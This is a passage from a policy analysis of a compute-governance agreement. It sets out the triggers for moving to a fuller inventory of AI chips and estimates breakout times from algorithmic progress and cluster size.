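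### When to move to a fuller inventory

An agreement should state in advance what would make the parties move to the next stage. Otherwise, whichever side benefited from the gaps could block the change. Four events would justify it:

- The parties lower the cap on training runs, so that a smaller number of unlisted chips could break it.
- Someone trains a model across ten or more sites below the threshold, using at least a tenth of the compute of the largest known run, with little loss of quality.
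- The declared total falls short of the expected stock by more than the tolerable gap, and the other party can't explain the difference within an agreed time.
- Inspectors or intelligence agencies find a cluster that a party should have listed.

The last two would need a neutral body to settle disputes. A government could invent a shortfall to gain access to its rival's companies, or dismiss a real shortfall as a statistical error. The evidence for the second is likely to be public, since researchers usually publish such results, although a developer working in secret might reach them first.

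The agreement needs a separate trigger for algorithmic progress, which can make a threshold obsolete without anyone breaking a rule. If an inventory takes a year to build, the parties have to start it while they still have more than six months' warning. At the eight-month halving rate, a year of progress cuts an 18-month breakout time to about six months. The parties could therefore agree to start the inventory when the largest unlisted cluster would need less than 18 months to train a model at the level that worries them.

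For a threshold of 10,000 H100e, that date depends heavily on which level of model the parties consider dangerous. If it is Grok 4's level, a cluster of that size needs four years to train such a model now and would need 18 months after about eleven months of progress. If the dangerous level takes ten times as much compute, the parties would have about three years. Both figures assume 16-bit training at a single site. Training in 8-bit would bring each date forward by eight months, leaving only about three months in the Grok 4 case. Parties worried about models at that level should therefore start building the inventory as soon as they sign.
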